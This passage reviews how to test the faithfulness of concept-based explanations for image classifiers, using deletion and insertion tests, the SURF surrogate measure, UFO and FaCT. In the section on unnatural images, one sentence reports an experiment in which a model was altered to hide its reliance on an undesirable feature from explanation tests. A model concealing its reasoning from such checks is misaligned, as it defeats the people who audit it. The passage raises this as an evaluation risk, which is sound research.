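Matching and prediction tasks test what people learn from an explanation. To check whether the explanation describes the classifier accurately, researchers test the classifier itself. Most of these tests hide or reveal concepts in a photograph and record how accuracy changes. A newer approach tries to calculate the class scores from the explanation, without changing the photograph. Results from the two approaches don't fully agree on whether HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD.

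### Hiding concepts in order of importance

Ghorbani and colleagues evaluated ACE with deletion and insertion tests, which later papers adapted. A deletion test starts with whole photographs and hides one concept at a time, beginning with the one the explanation ranks highest. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the concepts in the same order. If the ranking is right, the classifier's accuracy should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

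For example, suppose a classifier recognises 80% of police vans, and an explanation has three concepts. The livery covers 10% of the pixels, the windows 15% and the road 25%. One explanation ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse:

| Concepts hidden | Livery first: pixels hidden | Accuracy | Road first: pixels hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
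| 1 | 10% | 50% | 25% | 70% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |

Connecting the points with straight lines gives an accuracy curve for each order. The average height is about 38% when the livery comes first and 64% when the road comes first. Both curves start and end at the same points, so the whole difference comes from the order.

The curve also depends only on the order of the concepts, not on how far apart their relevance scores are. An explanation that scores the livery 9 and the windows 8 gets the same curve as one that scores them 9 and 1.

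### Results for MCD, HU-MCD and ConEx

Vielhaben and colleagues ran a deletion test on ten ImageNet classes with the newer version of ResNet-50, using enough concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5. Accuracy fell faster for MCD than for ACE or the k-means version of MCD. For the PCA version of ICE and MCD with perpendicular concepts, accuracy levelled off after the first concept was deleted, which suggests that the remaining concepts hardly mattered.

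Grobrügge and colleagues ran both tests on 500 validation images, 50 from each of the same ten classes. They hid or revealed only concepts present in at least 75% of the images. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in the deletion test. In the insertion test, ACE was close to random, while HU-MCD was better than MCD at some points and about equal at others. The paper presents these results as curves without an overall score, so it is hard to say how large HU-MCD's lead is.

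ACE was at a disadvantage in both papers because its only importance scores come from TCAV and apply to a whole class, while MCD and HU-MCD rank the concepts separately for each photograph. In the last feature layer, each run of TCAV can only give 0 or 1, which makes the scores nearly useless for ranking. If the researchers ran ACE on that layer, many of its concepts would have tied. ACE's poor results may therefore be due more to its importance scores than to its concepts.

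Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes and do report overall scores, which are areas under the accuracy curve:

| Method | ResNet-50: insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-50: deletion (lower is better) | ViT-B: insertion | ViT-B: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 | 35.3 | 10.4 |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 | 33.2 | 11.9 |
| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 | 31.0 | 13.2 |
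| ICE | 43.7 | 11.3 | 30.2 | 13.7 |

ConEx came first on all five networks in the study, but its lead over MCD was small and the table gives no margins of error. The comparison leaves out HU-MCD. The scores for ICE on ViT-B, a vision transformer, are also hard to interpret because ICE's usual factorisation doesn't allow negative numbers, which transformers produce. Kumar and Ahuja left ICE out of their own transformer test for this reason.

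Elisha and colleagues also tested ConEx's heat maps by deleting pixels instead of concepts. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ConEx scored 8.5, compared with 9.5 for the best of eight saliency methods. This test favours ConEx because ConEx weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when its region is blacked out, which is almost what the test measures.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. *FACE* (2025), which introduces another method for finding concepts, reports an insertion score of 0.91 for ICE on a ResNet-34, about twice ICE's score in the ConEx paper. *FACE* also counts a higher deletion score as better, while Elisha and colleagues count a lower one as better.

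### One concept for the whole object

A method can do well in a deletion test by putting the entire object into a single concept. If the three concepts in the example were merged into one, hiding it would lower accuracy from 80% to 20% in one step. No list of separate parts could produce a faster drop per concept. But the explanation would show only that the classifier relies on the police van, which an ordinary heat map already shows.

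Vielhaben and colleagues point out this problem themselves. They plot accuracy against the share of hidden pixels instead of the number of concepts, because different methods produce regions of different sizes. Measuring by pixels also makes merging less attractive. In the example, the merged concept's curve would have an average height of 50%, worse than the 38% for three well-ranked concepts. Merging can still improve the score if the single concept fits the object closely and the separate concepts include a lot of background.

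They conclude that a good curve should fall steeply, but not because of a single concept, so someone has to look at both the shape of the curve and the concepts. A single area score, like the one in the ConEx paper, discards this information.

The opposite problem occurs when a classifier has several ways to reach the same answer. If it can recognise a van from either the livery or the blue lights, hiding the livery alone changes nothing, even though the classifier normally uses it. *FACE* describes a similar pattern, in which revealing a few concepts often restores accuracy but removing them doesn't fully disrupt the predictions.

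### Unnatural images

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because there is no agreed way to delete a concept without affecting others, and because the edited image may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If someone covers a tyre with a grey disc and accuracy falls, the classifier may have relied on the tyre, or the disc itself may have caused the errors. Jain and colleagues saw the second effect when a ResNet-50 classified photographs with missing squares as crossword puzzles.

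This problem affects the insertion test more because the test starts with a fully hidden image, which is why Vielhaben and colleagues skipped it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) estimates that, with the usual fixed fills, images outside the classifier's normal range account for 80% of the insertion score. A good fill must remove a region's content without making the image unnatural to the classifier. To study this, the paper uses generated images for which the features in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. If the network's final layer is linear, such an image provides no evidence for any class.

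Deliberate deception is another risk. Kumar and Ahuja cite an experiment in which researchers changed how a model behaved on unnatural inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature. The model still used the feature on ordinary inputs, but an explanation based on edited inputs did not reveal this.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several attempts to repair deletion tests. ROAR retrains the model on images with the content removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained model isn't the one that needs explaining. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the gaps with estimated values, after its developers found that the shape of the hidden area can reveal the class. As a simpler safeguard, the paper's own method also deletes the same number of randomly chosen items. If accuracy falls just as far, the drop comes from the deletion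 itself, not the importance of the deleted content. Grobrügge and colleagues include a random baseline in their curves, which helps rule out deletion itself as the explanation for HU-MCD's results.

The objection may be less serious for comparisons between methods than for absolute scores. Elisha and colleagues tried black, noise, blur and patches from other images as fills, and the differences between methods changed by less than 2%. But each comparison used the same fill for every method, and the differences are harder to trust when each method gets its own.

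CRAFT instead deletes concepts in feature space. It sets a concept's score to zero, rebuilds the feature vector and records the change in the logit. Kumar and Ahuja object that the rebuilt vector may also be unnatural. This matters if several non-linear layers follow, because their response to unusual inputs is unpredictable. But if only a final linear layer follows, removing a concept lowers the logit by exactly the concept's contribution, whether or not the vector is realistic, so the test adds nothing to the original calculation.

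### Did HU-MCD and its rivals face the same test?

Probably not. Kumar and Ahuja list the ways in which the three methods delete concepts:

| Method | How it hides a region |
|---|---|
| ACE | Fills it with grey |
| MCD | Inpaints it from the surrounding pixels |
| HU-MCD | Uses layer masking to make the network ignore it |

Grobrügge and colleagues say they followed the "original implementation details" for ACE and MCD. If this includes the fill, each method's curve comes from a different test. They don't say that all three methods used the same fill.

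Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 stays more accurate with layer masking than with grey fill. Layer masking should therefore slow the fall in accuracy in a deletion test, which would put HU-MCD at a disadvantage against ACE. In an insertion test, it should make partly revealed images easier to classify, which would give HU-MCD an advantage. HU-MCD's lead over ACE is therefore fairly convincing in the deletion test, but in the insertion test it may come partly from the masking. The comparison with MCD is harder to judge because inpainting can restore some of the hidden content.

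The masking test in HU-MCD's supplement has a similar gap. Grobrügge and colleagues recalculated both curves with grey fill, but they don't say whether they used grey only to compute the concepts and their importance, or also to hide the concepts during the test. If they did both, better insertion results with layer masking wouldn't prove that the importance scores had improved.

An easy fix would be to let each method choose its regions and their order, then hide the regions with the same fill for every method. Repeating the comparison with a few different fills would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the fill.

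The tests in both papers also never hide the residual regions, which MCD and HU-MCD assign to no concept. Grobrügge and colleagues assume these regions have little conceptual significance. If hiding them lowered accuracy as much as hiding the top concepts, the explanation would be missing something important, but the published curves would look the same.

### Calculating the class scores from the explanation

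Kumar and Ahuja avoid edited images with a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). A surrogate is a simple function that tries to reproduce the classifier's output from the explanation alone. The smaller its errors, the more faithful the explanation. They set three requirements:

- The surrogate should be simple, because it represents the reasoning that a person has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.
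- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance of each concept.
- The errors should cover all classes, not just the one that the classifier chose.

SURF's surrogate multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ,

where ŷᵢ is the estimated logit of class i, sᵢₖ is the score of its concept k in the photograph and αᵢₖ is the importance of that concept. The classifier's bias is added at the end. If the surrogate works with separate locations instead of one averaged feature vector, it also sums over the locations. It has no parameters to train.

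SURF then measures two errors over N images and C classes:

logit error = (1 / NC) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = (1 / 2N) Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

Both sums run over all images and classes. The true logits and probabilities are yᵢ and pᵢ, and those from the explanation are ŷᵢ and p̂ᵢ. The probability error is the share of probability, from 0 to 1, that the surrogate gives to the wrong classes.

For example, suppose the livery on a police van has a score of 2 and an importance of 1.5, and the tyres have a score of 1 and an importance of 1. The estimated logit for "police van" is then 2×1.5 + 1×1 = 4. With three classes and no bias, the full comparison might be:

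| Class | True logit | Estimated logit | True probability | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police van | 5 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Taxi | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Ox | 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The logit error is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1, and the probability error is about 0.29. The surrogate picks the right class, so a measure based only on the top class would show no error, even though the explanation makes an ox look as likely as a taxi.

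Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because each can understate some mistakes. Probabilities depend mostly on the classes with the highest logits, so the probability error can be small even when the logits of other classes are far off. The logit error weights all classes equally, which dilutes a mistake about the predicted class.

### A sanity check with random explanations

No one knows the true faithfulness score of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose quality they controlled. They used a ResNet-50 they had retrained to recognise the 101 object classes in the Caltech-101 photo dataset.

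A perfect explanation is easy to construct for a linear final layer. The logit without its bias is φ · w, which equals |w| times φ · (w/|w|). The direction w/|w| can therefore serve as the only concept for the class, with |w| as its importance. Kumar and Ahuja then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and finally replaced the directions too. A good measure should get worse as the explanation does. The table gives the probability error for SURF and for the surrogates that ICE and Yeh and colleagues use:

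| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | Yeh and colleagues' surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate ignores the importances, so it gives a perfect score even when they are random. SURF detects random importances, even though its surrogate still chose the same class as the classifier 97.5% of the time when using them. This is further evidence that agreement on the winning class is a weak measure of faithfulness.

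The surrogate of Yeh and colleagues, which includes a small trained network, did badly with the perfect explanation and much better with a random one, when it should have done the opposite. This may be partly due to poor training. In the perfect case, the concept scores contain the logits up to a fixed scale and the bias, so a well-trained network should come close to the right answer. The result is still a good argument against trained surrogates, because it is hard to tell whether a bad score comes from the explanation or from the training.

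### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja next applied SURF to explanations of the same classifier, with five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder also had 505 concepts in total, but all classes shared them and it used five at a time. The last row is from the sanity check, for comparison.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
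| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaces about a fifth of the probability, and by this measure CRAFT is hardly better than a random explanation.

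CRAFT's score understates how faithful its concepts are, because SURF uses CRAFT's importance values in a way they weren't designed for. These values are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, not amounts of logit. In the earlier example, the photograph had 3 units of concept A and 1 unit of concept B, and the indices were 0.96 and 0.04. SURF would calculate 3×0.96 + 1×0.04 = 2.92 and subtract 1 for the bias, giving about 2 instead of the true logit of 18. The concepts account for 17 of the 18. ICE may have a similar problem, since Kumar and Ahuja computed its importances with TCAV, and ordinary TCAV scores also run from 0 to 1.

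Wrong units don't fully explain the surrogates' poor agreement with the classifier. Kumar and Ahuja also checked whether the surrogates ranked the classes in the same order as the classifier, which ignores the overall size of the logits. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, CRAFT scored only 0.07 and ICE 0.09. HU-MCD and MCD did little better at about 0.15, and the sparse autoencoder reached 0.37.

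A likely reason is that most of these methods find the concepts for each class using only images of that class. The concepts for "ox" may describe oxen well and still give nonsense for a photograph of a van. SURF counts this error because it covers all classes. The error may not matter to someone who only wants to know which features raised the score for "police van", but someone who asks why the classifier chose "police van" over "taxi" needs an explanation that works for both classes.

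The ranking also depends on the network. On InceptionV3, MCD had a much lower probability error than ICE (0.33 against 0.60), but on VGG11, an older network, ICE did better (0.62 against 0.74). On a MobileNetV2 predicting facial attributes, MCD had a lower logit error than the sparse autoencoder (2.8 against 3.2). HU-MCD appears only in the ResNet-50 test because its masking requires changes to the network, so its position in the table rests on one classifier and one dataset.

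### The part nobody can read

MCD and HU-MCD have substantial errors under SURF, even though their contributions add up exactly to the logit. The errors arise because that sum includes the residual, which Kumar and Ahuja set to zero since people can't interpret it.

For these two methods, SURF's estimate is the sum of the concept relevances, so the error for each logit is the relevance of the residual, which was 1 out of 10 in the earlier MCD example. In the benchmark, the average size of this error was 2.60 for MCD and 1.97 for HU-MCD. The random explanation's estimated contributions are close to zero, so its error of 3.17 is about the size of a typical logit before the bias. By that standard, the residual is roughly four-fifths the size of a typical logit in MCD and three-fifths in HU-MCD. These averages include all 101 classes, so the residual is probably smaller for the class actually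 in the photograph.

The exact sum is poor evidence of faithfulness, because it is exact for any choice of concepts. The residual is still worth including in the explanation. MCD shows where it is active and how much it adds to the score, so people can see how much remains unexplained.

### HU-MCD or MCD?

HU-MCD's lead in the table depends on the number of concepts. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the ResNet-50 test with longer lists of concepts and found that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both had few concepts, but less faithful when both had more. As concepts were added, HU-MCD and MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while ICE and CRAFT improved little or got worse. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated.

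This qualifies the claim by Grobrügge and colleagues that HU-MCD is more faithful. Their own experiments used 11 to 20 clusters per class, but the benchmark table uses five, so HU-MCD may look better in the table than it would in normal use.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the tests check different parts of HU-MCD. A deletion test checks whether the regions HU-MCD marks as important affect the classifier. SURF checks only the calculation from the whole photograph's feature vector to the logits. It uses the concept subspaces that HU-MCD derived from the segments, but it doesn't test the segment maps that people see. A wheel concept could therefore get a good SURF score even if its value came mostly from the road around the wheel.

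### What SURF can't measure

SURF applies only to a final linear layer. Earlier layers don't relate linearly to the class scores, so a simple weighted sum would fail even if the concepts were right. SURF is therefore of limited use for CRAFT's sub-concepts, for example, which come from an earlier layer. Kumar and Ahuja leave an extension to earlier layers for future work.

SURF also has a whole-object problem. The perfect explanation in the sanity check has one concept per class, which is the direction of that class's weights. It reproduces every logit exactly, but each concept's most typical images would be the ones the classifier scores highest for that class. Someone shown a row of police vans would not learn whether the livery or the lights mattered.

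Kumar and Ahuja didn't test any explanations on people, and they recommend reporting SURF together with a test of interpretability. Requiring the surrogate to be simple, as they do, doesn't replace such a test, because concepts can be hard to recognise even when their relevances are easy to add up.

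## Does making concepts understandable make them less faithful?

Many researchers think so. Kumar and Ahuja write that simplifying an explanation to make it interpretable inevitably makes it less faithful, and Zhang and colleagues expected ICE to face the same conflict. The argument is that ResNet-50 represents an image with 2,048 numbers, but few people want an explanation with more than 32 concepts, so the explanation has to merge or leave out most of what the network computes.

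The faithfulness lost by shortening an explanation depends on which concepts it shows and how they are grouped, as well as how many there are. Suppose the logit for a police van is 10, with 4 from the livery, 3 from the windows, 2 from the blue lights and 1 from the tyres. An explanation limited to two of these parts can account for at most 7, by showing the livery and the windows. One that shows the livery and the tyres accounts for only 5. Of the 5 points it misses, 3 are due to the limit and 2 to the poor choice of parts. Merging the livery and the lights into "police markings" and showing them with the windows would raise the total to 9, but readers could no longer tell whether the livery or the lights mattered more.

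### UFO: both aims in one formula

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, turned the two aims into quantities that a computer can optimise. Their method needs a set of images that people have labelled with concepts, such as "bed" or "tree". It learns one function that turns the network's features into concept scores and another that turns the concept scores into class scores. Both are usually linear. Each aim has three levels:

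| Level | Faithfulness: what the explanation must reproduce | Understandability: how it expresses a concept |
|---|---|---|
| High | All class scores, for every possible image | Present or absent |
| Middle | All class scores, for the labelled images | A probability from 0 to 1 |
| Low | Only the predicted class, for the labelled images | Any number |

Simpler forms of a concept score carry less information. If the network's score for "bed" is 3 in one photograph and 1 in another, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.73, but both photographs are simply labeled "present".

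The method then minimises

λ₁ L_mimic + λ₂ L_align.

L_mimic measures how far the explanation's output is from the network's. At the middle level of faithfulness, it adds up the distances between their class scores. At the low level, it penalises the explanation for giving a low probability to the class the network predicted. L_align penalises concept scores that disagree with the human labels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two, and a further penalty removes concepts until 16 or 32 are left. No one can check every possible image, so the high level of faithfulness cannot be established, which leaves six combinations.

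Ramaswamy and colleagues tested these on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. One version of the network distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes and another sorted scenes into 16 groups. The table shows the average gap between the explanation's output and the network's, so lower is better:

| Form of the concepts | Indoor/outdoor, all scores | Indoor/outdoor, predicted class | 16 groups, all scores | 16 groups, predicted class |
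|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probability | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Any number | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become more understandable. If so, the gap should shrink from top to bottom in all four columns, but it does so only in the third. In the first column, probabilities do worse than "present or absent". In the two columns for the predicted class, probabilities do best, and for indoor and outdoor scenes, unrestricted numbers do by far the worst.

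The columns for the predicted class are a poor test, however, because those explanations only had to predict the same class as the network, while the table measures how closely they match all its scores. An explanation can predict the same class every time and still be much too confident, and unrestricted numbers probably make this easier. The columns for all scores are a fairer test, and in them the gap with unrestricted numbers is less than half the gap with "present or absent". This is reasonable evidence that the simplest form is less faithful, but not that each step towards simplicity reduces faithfulness further.

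Simplicity may not explain all of the loss of faithfulness. The explanations that use "present or absent" take those values from the human labels, not from the network. If an annotator marked a bed that the network failed to detect, the bed still counts as present in the explanation. The candidate concepts also differed between the three forms, because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed strongly correlated concepts separately for each one.

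The success of unrestricted numbers is also less impressive than it looks, because the final layer computes just two scores from the features to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, and 16 unrestricted numbers can easily encode both. The score labelled "bed" can therefore contain information unrelated to beds, as long as it roughly agrees with the labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention this possibility. Such an explanation follows the network closely, but a reader who assumes the "bed" score reflects only beds will misunderstand it.

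UFO also defines understandability entirely by formula, and no one tested its explanations on people. One version explained individual scene types. When the explanation used "present or absent" and had to match all the scores, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow. When it only had to match the predicted class, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. Some of these may count against "bedroom", since the ranking ignores whether a concept raises or lowers the score. Both explanations have the highest level of understandability by UFO's formula, although most people would surely find the first one easier to follow. Across the six settings, two explanations of the same class typically shared only one or two of their top ten concepts.

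### ICE's three ways to divide the features

UFO keeps the number of concepts fixed, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied it from 5 to 50 when they compared PCA, NMF and clustering within ICE, using all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species. They rebuilt the feature vectors from the concepts and measured how much the network's predictions changed.

PCA was the most faithful, followed closely by NMF, and clustering was the least faithful. All three became more faithful with more concepts, but NMF fell further behind PCA. People were best at matching regions to NMF's concepts and worst at matching them to PCA's.

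For a given number of directions, PCA reconstructs the feature vectors it was fitted to with the smallest possible squared error. NMF rules out negative numbers, which makes its reconstruction less accurate but its concepts far easier for people to recognise. With at least 30 concepts per class, Zhang and colleagues could have replaced the original network with either approximation and lost only 2 to 5% in accuracy.

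Clustering is an exception to the trade-off between understandability and faithfulness, because it was less faithful than NMF and no easier for people to understand.

These results may make NMF look more faithful than it is. Zhang and colleagues measured errors in the logits only for the correct class of each image. NMF did much worse in the SURF benchmark, which covers all classes.

### Whose units are the segments?

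Methods such as HU-MCD take their regions from SAM, which learned what to outline from human judgements, and the classifier may divide images differently. This is a more serious objection than a slightly larger error. Vielhaben and colleagues raised the same objection to the superpixels in ACE, and it is stronger for SAM because people find SAM's regions so convincing.

Suppose a classifier recognises vans partly by the place where a tyre meets its shadow on the road. SAM puts the tyre in one segment and the road in another, so no segment contains the whole pattern. The tyre segments would still form a neat cluster that people could easily name. But people would then expect the classifier to respond to a tyre hanging on a garage wall, and it might not.

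Vielhaben and colleagues don't steer MCD towards concepts that people already know, because steering a post-hoc explanation changes only the description of the model and can make the model look more interpretable than it is. Steering a concept bottleneck model during training is different, since it changes the model and may make it easier to interpret. They also expect deep networks to rely partly on features that people wouldn't recognise.

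Grobrügge and colleagues partly address this concern by using SAM only to propose regions. HU-MCD then groups and scores those regions with the classifier's own features and weights. Two kinds of wheel that look alike to people can therefore end up in different concepts if the classifier's features for them differ.

This answers the objection to how the segments are grouped, but not to where SAM cuts them. Clustering can separate tyres from windows, but it can't find a pattern that no segment contains. The residual could show that something is missing. In HU-MCD's main experiments, 21 to 35% of the squared length of the class weights lay outside the concepts. Some of this may be due to SAM's cuts, but HU-MCD also drops small segments and keeps only the leading directions of each cluster. Nobody has measured these effects separately.

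### Regions drawn by people, tested on a network

If human outlines were foreign to a network, it should struggle to recognise an image from them. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, ran an experiment that can help to check this. They took 60 scene photographs and hid all but the most important 5% of each. They chose the visible part in four ways:

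- **Gaze:** where 25 people had looked while classifying the photograph.
- **Drawing:** the area that the same people had outlined as most relevant.
- **Grad-CAM:** the hottest part of the heat map for a ResNet-152.
- **XRAI:** the most important part for the same network according to a method that first divides the image into segments.

A new group of 24 people saw a word such as "lighthouse" and then one of these partly hidden images, and decided whether the two matched. In a first experiment, a wrong word could come from a completely different kind of scene, so people could rule out "desert" without recognising what they saw. In the second, with another 24 people, a lighthouse was paired only with "lighthouse" or "windmill". The table shows how often people were wrong in the second experiment. The last column shows how often the network ranked the right class among its top five out of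 365, for photographs of objects:

| Visible region | People's errors: objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes | Network correct: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

The network did best with the regions that people had drawn, even though Grad-CAM and XRAI were supposed to show what the network itself used. This suggests that human outlines can be useful to a classifier. On objects, both people and the network also did better with XRAI's regions than with Grad-CAM's, so the regions that were easier for people were also more useful to the network.

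People found the gaze and drawing regions almost equally easy to understand, but the network recognised more than twice as many objects from the drawing regions. A region that is easy to understand may therefore be of little use to the network. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network recognised fewer objects from gaze regions because these consisted of scattered blobs. Part of the difference may also come from the masking, because the hidden area was black, which can mislead a ResNet.

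XRAI's results also show that dividing an image into segments doesn't always help people. For indoor scenes, XRAI often picked chair seats, table legs or dark computer screens, which were hard to identify on their own. Grad-CAM tended to pick the dishes on a dining table, which made the room easy to recognize. When 32 of the participants rated how well each region showed its class, XRAI scored 4.5 out of 10 for indoor scenes and Grad-CAM scored 7.2.

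The study is a limited test of HU-MCD. It used neither SAM nor concepts shared across images. It included only 20 photographs of objects, so the network's lead with drawings over XRAI is just six correct answers (16 against 10). The network got no indoor scenes right with any of the four regions, and at most three of 20 landscapes. The test also measures whether a region is enough to recognise the image, not whether the network relied on that region in the full photograph. For example, a network might recognise a lighthouse from its tower but normally rely on the coastline.

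### FaCT: making the concepts part of the model

Another way to avoid the conflict is to make the classifier use the concepts that the explanation shows. The model in *FaCT* does this by combining a sparse autoencoder with a special kind of network called a B-cos network. A unit in such a network computes

output = |cos(w, x)|^(B−1) × (w · x),

where x is the input, w holds the unit's weights, scaled to length 1, and B is a number greater than 1. The first factor is close to 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and close to 0 when the two are nearly perpendicular.

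For example, let B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (4, 3). Then w · x is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is their product, about 4.6. This equals an ordinary weighted sum with the weights (0.576, 0.768), to which each component of x contributes about 2.3. These weights hold only for this x, but the contributions add up exactly to the output. The same is true of a stack of such layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

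FaCT inserts the autoencoder between two layers. The later layers receive only the features rebuilt from the concepts, so nothing the concepts miss can affect the prediction. The concepts' contributions therefore add up to the logit without a residual, even at earlier layers, where MCD's sum fails. In one photograph, an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

The loss of information now lowers accuracy instead of making the explanation unfaithful. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks for every layer tested. Allowing more concepts per image raised accuracy, and earlier layers needed more of them. So the trade-off between short and complete explanations remains, but the explanation exactly describes the model that makes the prediction. This approach doesn't help explain an existing ResNet-50, because that network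 has no B-cos layers.

An exact sum also doesn't show what would happen without a concept, since removing it changes the weights of the others. The researchers tested removal on 400 ImageNet images by deleting concepts in order of their contribution. Accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the same concepts by gradients or Sobol indices. At earlier layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, which the researchers suspect represent average features. A faithful explanation has to include these concepts, but they tell someone almost nothing about why the network chose "school bus".

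The researchers asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts were, from 1 to 5. They randomly chose 200 concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 single channels of the B-cos network for comparison. Each question showed the ten images that most strongly activated a concept or channel. The concepts scored much higher than the channels at both layers.

Some volunteers saw the images for the 200 concepts with the relevant pixels highlighted, and others saw them without highlighting. Highlighting raised the scores of early concepts by about half a point on average, but this average seems to include only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Each version had only about four raters, so some of these concepts must have scored low by chance, and their scores would tend to be higher with a second group of raters even if highlighting had no effect.

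The comparison with single channels is more convincing, but channels are a weak baseline, and people can give high ratings to concepts they don't understand. The volunteers didn't have to match regions to concepts or predict the model's answers, and they saw no concepts from CRAFT or MCD. The study therefore shows that concepts with exact contributions can still make sense to people, but not that they make more sense than concepts from post-hoc methods.

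### Which losses are unavoidable?

A short list of concepts can be faithful. The perfect explanation in SURF's sanity check had only one concept per class, although its prototypes would just show the whole object. An explanation that must be short and also break the class into parts people can recognise becomes incomplete, because most networks use more parts than fit in a short list.

Shortening a list of concepts always makes the explanation less complete, but it doesn't have to make it wrong. In the example at the start of this section, a list with the livery and the windows leaves out 3 of the 10 points. If the explanation includes those 3 points as a residual, everything in it is still true. If it leaves out the residual, or names a concept "tyre" when the network responds to a tyre with its shadow, the reader comes away with a false belief.

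Even with the same completeness, a method can divide the features in very different ways. Vielhaben and colleagues compared three methods for which the concepts covered half the squared length of the class weights:

| Method | Concepts per class | Directions per concept | Average distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 0.83 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.19 |
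| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 1.57 |

A distance of 0 means two concepts coincide, and 1.57 means they are perpendicular. The k-means concepts, which looked broad and hard to tell apart, are also the closest together. With PCA, one concept was broad and the rest were narrow. Vielhaben and colleagues judged the prototypes without running a study with participants, but the differences are large. All three methods score the same on completeness, so a method can make its concepts clearer without covering less of the classifier.

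Choosing a simpler concept bottleneck model doesn't make the explanation less faithful, though the model may be less accurate. *Clarity* (2026) describes a trade-off between a model's flexibility and its interpretability. For a photograph of chaparral, a type of shrubland, with 13 labelled concepts, one model used 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct. A more flexible model used 54, of which 11 were correct. The shorter list is easier to read, but it belongs to a different model. A faithful explanation of the more flexible model would have to include all 54 concepts, including the incorrect ones.

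HU-MCD did better than ACE, a poor older method, both with people and in the deletion test, so clearer concepts didn't make the explanations less faithful. MCD is stronger than ACE, and it overtook HU-MCD in the SURF benchmark as the lists of concepts grew. This could be because SAM's segments capture the main things a classifier uses but miss some of the rest, although a benchmark with a single network can't confirm the cause. If so, cleaner outlines reduce faithfulness mainly in long explanations, which people find hard to use anyway.
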